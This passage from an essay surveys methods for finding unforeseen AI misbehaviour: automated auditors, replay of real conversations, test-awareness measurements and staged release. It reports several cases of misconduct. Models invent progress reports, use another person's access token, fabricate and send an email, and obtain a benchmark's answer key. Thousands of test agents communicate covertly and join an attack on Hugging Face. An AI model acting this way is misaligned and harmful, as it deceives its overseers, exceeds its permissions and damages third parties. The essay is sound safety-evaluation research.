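No person specified any of these tasks, so the premise is false if "someone" means a human evaluator. A defender could reply that the scientist specified each task before the subject attempted it, and that a model can't propose a test for something it has no concept of. That is true, but the scientist doesn't need to know anything about the model it is testing. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, and it still found failures in a version of Llama 3 released the following year. (That model was weaker than GPT-4o, whereas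 a forecaster would usually need an older model to test a stronger one. The tasks were also single text questions, without tools.)

The failed tasks may be the most useful part of the archive for a forecaster, because they form a long list of things the next model might be the first to do. Evaluators can rerun them as soon as that model exists.

### Automated auditors

Single questions can't show how a model behaves over a long conversation or with access to a company's files. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is a free tool for exploring such settings. An auditor model invents a situation, plays the user and simulates the tools. If an approach fails, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another. A judge model then scores the transcript on 36 scales. Some cover specific behaviours, such as deceiving the user, and others cover anything that deserves attention.

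Anthropic ran 111 scenarios on 14 models with five different auditors, producing 555 transcripts per model. Some models, acting as agents in fictional organisations, tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders. They sometimes did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets or dumping clean water into the sea. After reading transcripts from one model, the researchers listed four factors that might influence this behaviour and varied them one at a time, which an ordinary evaluation could do once the search had found the behaviour.

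People still supply most of the ideas for scenarios. Anthropic found that models were poor at inventing scenarios from scratch but good at producing variations on one. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, and Anthropic says the tool has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In a later study of harmful behaviour by agents, Anthropic's researchers still thought of the scenarios themselves. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that results can also depend on the background material the auditor receives. Automated auditing therefore weakens the premise about specified behaviours without refuting it, because a person usually names the situation and the search is used to find out what the model does in it.

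Researchers need models with known odd behaviours to learn how much an auditor misses. *AuditBench* (2026) provides models with hidden behaviours for this purpose, much as the password-locked models did for hidden abilities. In one of its set-ups, Petri runs 106 scenarios three times each on a model. An AI investigator then gets the 50 transcripts that the judge rated most bizarre and concerning, and can read any of them in full.

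### Estimating what a search has missed

Evaluators can also estimate how much a search has missed without knowing what it missed. Suppose they sort 10,000 transcripts by the kind of behaviour each one shows, and 40 kinds appear exactly once. If they removed one transcript at random and treated it as new, it would show a kind of behaviour not seen in the rest only if it were one of those 40. The chance that the next transcript will show an unseen kind is therefore about 40 in 10,000, or 0.4%. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate, after I. J. Good and Alan Turing.

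At a chance of 0.4%, a service that handles a million conversations a day would have about 4,000 a day that show a kind of behaviour its evaluators have never seen. The estimate doesn't show how many unseen kinds there are or whether any of them is dangerous. The same 0.4% could come from 40 kinds that each occur once in 10,000 conversations or from 4,000 kinds that each occur once in a million. The estimate also depends on how finely the evaluators sort behaviours, because they could count two sorts of lie as one kind or two.

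Lu and colleagues found that about 20% of the scientist's proposals were still new after 5,000 rounds, so the search was far from complete, even though repeated runs produced consistent collections of tasks.

The estimate fails when the model or setting changes, because it assumes that the next transcript comes from the same source as the first 10,000. A new model might do something in 5% of conversations that the old model never did. The old model might also behave in new ways if it gets new tools or starts to work with other agents. Jones and colleagues' method, which forecasts rare behaviours that already have names, has the same weakness. Evaluators who want to know what a new model might do therefore need transcripts from that model, preferably in the settings where people will use it.

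### Replaying real conversations

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI searches real conversations for problems that no tester would think of. AI judges find conversations in which the user's mood worsened, then work out whether ChatGPT did something wrong. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to break OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and invented progress reports while the user waited for hours. The judges also reproduced known differences between three generations of models without being told what faults to expect. But this method finds problems only after release.

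In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues test a new model before release by having it continue old conversations. They cut off a random conversation with the current model after one of the user's messages, and the new model writes the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and graders count the known kinds. After release, the researchers repeat the measurements on real conversations to see how accurate the forecasts were.

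The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The replay correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall 84% of the time among kinds whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same. The replay was closer than that assumption on 8 of the 11 kinds that changed substantially, but on only 3 of the 9 that did not.

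Replay also lets researchers make checkable forecasts about behaviours nobody has named. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT at a rate of about 0.003% or more. Their audit of real conversations found none. However, a similar audit was used to search the replayed conversations, which weakens this evidence because both searches could have missed a behaviour that the audit could not recognise.

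The researchers know of only one significant new misbehaviour from this period, "calculator hacking", which appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. An audit of replayed conversations would have found this before release, but the researchers established that in hindsight, and the behaviour was fairly common. They later predicted a rate of 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2.

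Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the real product. If the software had matched perfectly, the largest error from using old conversations would have been a factor of about 2.5. Matching is hardest for agents, because an unreleased model with access to live systems could do the damage the test is meant to predict. They therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses. A third model, asked to pick the real record from a pair, at first chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator could consult the original conversation, the code and similar records, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

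The choice of test conversations can reverse a finding. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 compares the model with its predecessor, Opus 4.5. In live conversations that users had rated or safety filters had flagged, Opus 4.6 more often misrepresented how much of a task it had finished. When Anthropic replayed conversations in which older models had misbehaved, Opus 4.6 did this less often than Opus 4.5. Replaying old failures shows whether a new model repeats them, but can easily miss situations where the new model fails and older ones didn't.

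Replay puts the new model into old situations, so it can't show what people will ask of a more capable model, or what the model will do with tools its predecessor lacked. It can also miss very rare behaviours. If a model does something catastrophic once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has less than a 10% chance of catching it.

### Models that recognise a test

All these searches can mislead evaluators if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Replay has a large advantage here. Williams and colleagues showed records of GPT-5.2's work to separate copies of the model and asked whether each record came from a test or real use. They also measured how often GPT-5.2's written reasoning discussed how someone might be checking or scoring its work.

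| Source of the record | Judged to be a test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 29% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 1.5% |

The judgements relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. These judgements show what GPT-5.2 can recognise when asked, but it may notice less while working.

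Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. To measure this effect in Opus 4.6, Anthropic recorded the network's internal activity on pairs of prompts, one describing a test and the other an ordinary conversation. The differences between the paired recordings gave four patterns associated with testing, and the researchers suppressed each one during Petri-style audits. Suppressing one pattern moderately increased misbehaviour, mainly by making the model more willing to help with misuse. Suppressing each of the others had a much smaller effect.

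Ordinary audits may therefore make Opus 4.6 look somewhat safer than it is. Anthropic suggests that suspecting a test may instead be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it would be just as careful with real users. Suppression did not change the model's scores on two sets of biology questions, so there was no sign that it was hiding knowledge. But suppression was only partly effective. In one contrived scenario, the model almost stopped mentioning that it might be in a test, while its internal activity still often indicated that it recognised one.

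Developers are also trying to make tests harder for models to recognise, and Petri 2.0 included changes to do this. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) tests whether giving the auditor more computing power and the software used in real deployments makes its scenarios more convincing.

### Comparing versions from the inside

Searching a model's internals can reveal a change that doesn't show in its behaviour. Anthropic uses sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's internal activity into thousands of features. Many features respond to a recognisable theme, such as uncertainty or science fiction. The researchers run the same text through several post-training checkpoints, rank the features by how much their activity has changed, and inspect those that changed most. They don't have to decide in advance which themes to look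 for.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, this revealed a large increase in features related to recognising tests. In Opus 4.6, it found nothing especially worrying. Features related to factual accuracy became more active on honesty tests, as Anthropic had intended. A feature related to spiritual and metaphysical content also became more active across many evaluations, which nobody seems to have intended.

Comparing two generations this way is harder than comparing checkpoints from one training run. Those checkpoints share most of their structure, but the features of networks trained separately may not correspond. Researchers also have to choose which text to run through the models. A comparison based on ordinary chats won't reveal a feature that becomes active only when a hundred agents work together.

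### Releasing a model in stages

Staged release lets a developer see how a model behaves in real work before the public can use it. Anthropic gave its staff several versions of Opus 4.6 during late training and collected hundreds of observations. In one case, an employee asked the model to submit a code change to a website where it wasn't logged in. The model found an access token, was aware that it belonged to someone else, and used it instead of asking the employee to log in.

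Anthropic wrote new tests for "over-eager" behaviour because people had already reported cases like this. When the model controlled a computer through its screen, it worked around obstacles without permission more often than earlier models did, even when its instructions discouraged this. When it was asked to forward an email that did not exist, it sometimes wrote one and sent it.

Anthropic also used AI models to search records that nobody had time to read. One monitored about 10% of the model's actions when staff used it for programming. Another summarised several hundred thousand training transcripts and rated how surprising or worrying they were. Checking only a sample makes rare behaviours easier to miss. If a behaviour occurs in one task in 10,000, staff who run 30,000 tasks have about a 95% chance of triggering it at least once, but a monitor that checks a tenth of those tasks has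 about a 26% chance of encountering it.

Developers can spot new behaviours earliest in training transcripts, which exist before anyone uses the model. Internal release can reveal them later, but it exposes the developer's own systems to the model. Neither helps before the new model exists, unless the previous generation already showed traces of the behaviour.

### Two surprises in 2026

In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the scores it had published for Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. According to the system card's change log, an improved method for detecting cheating had flagged unintended solutions that the original method missed, three in the best single-agent run and 11 in a multi-agent run. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), a partly machine-written summary of press reports, says that the model had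 detected that it was taking a test, worked out which one, and obtained the answers. Anthropic's count covers every kind of unintended solution, so the model may have done this in only some of those cases.

The behaviour occurred in 11 of about 1,250 problems, or less than 1%. That total is inferred from the single-agent score, which fell by 0.24 percentage points when three answers were marked as wrong. A random sample of 100 problems would have had about a 40% chance of including none of the 11.

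Replay would probably not have revealed it, because ordinary users' questions don't come with an answer key. But both parts of the behaviour were visible beforehand, and the surprise was their combination. The comparison of internals had shown a growing recognition of tests in Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic's staff had seen Opus 4.6 take shortcuts that nobody had approved. I think the best chance of an earlier warning was to have a judge read the full transcripts of benchmark runs by this model's checkpoints and its predecessors, and flag any unexpected route to an answer, which doesn't require guessing the route in advance.

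The second surprise was much larger. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers a hacking test that OpenAI began on 8 July with tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test would score them. Many of the agents that first looked for a way to cheat had tasks that a mistake in the test had made impossible. Some agents risked their own scores to get information for the group, and the group achieved things no agent could have achieved alone.

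METR's account has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though METR calls these agents often unreliable. One investigator wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack had surprised them.

Tests of single agents could have shown the motive. When Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 impossible programming tasks, it cheated on 50% of them, and on 23% when told not to. But such tests could not have shown the cooperation, which occurred in a new setting. The most promising design would have been a long trial in a sealed environment with many agents, some facing impossible tasks.

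The trial would have had to be large. METR doesn't give the exact number of agents, but if there were 30,000, 4% joined in. If each agent independently had a 4% chance of joining, a trial with ten agents would include at least two that joined only 6% of the time, while a trial with 100 would do so 91% of the time. The trial would probably have needed more agents than this estimate, because many joined only after finding others already talking.

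The trial would also have had to last for days. The main exchange of messages began on the evening of 8 July and involved more than 50 agents within a few hours, but the attack did not start until 11 July. A one-day trial would have revealed the communication but not the attack. In the real run, a monitor that flagged the first messages between supposedly isolated agents would have given OpenAI more than two days' warning, even if nobody had foreseen what the agents would do next.

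There may also have been earlier signs, since METR mentions previous incidents during training, which it did not investigate. According to The Decoder, METR has since proposed that investigators of such cases check whether the misbehaviour emerged suddenly and whether particular training runs had reinforced it. If training had reinforced the misbehaviour gradually, a search of the training transcripts could have found it before the test began.
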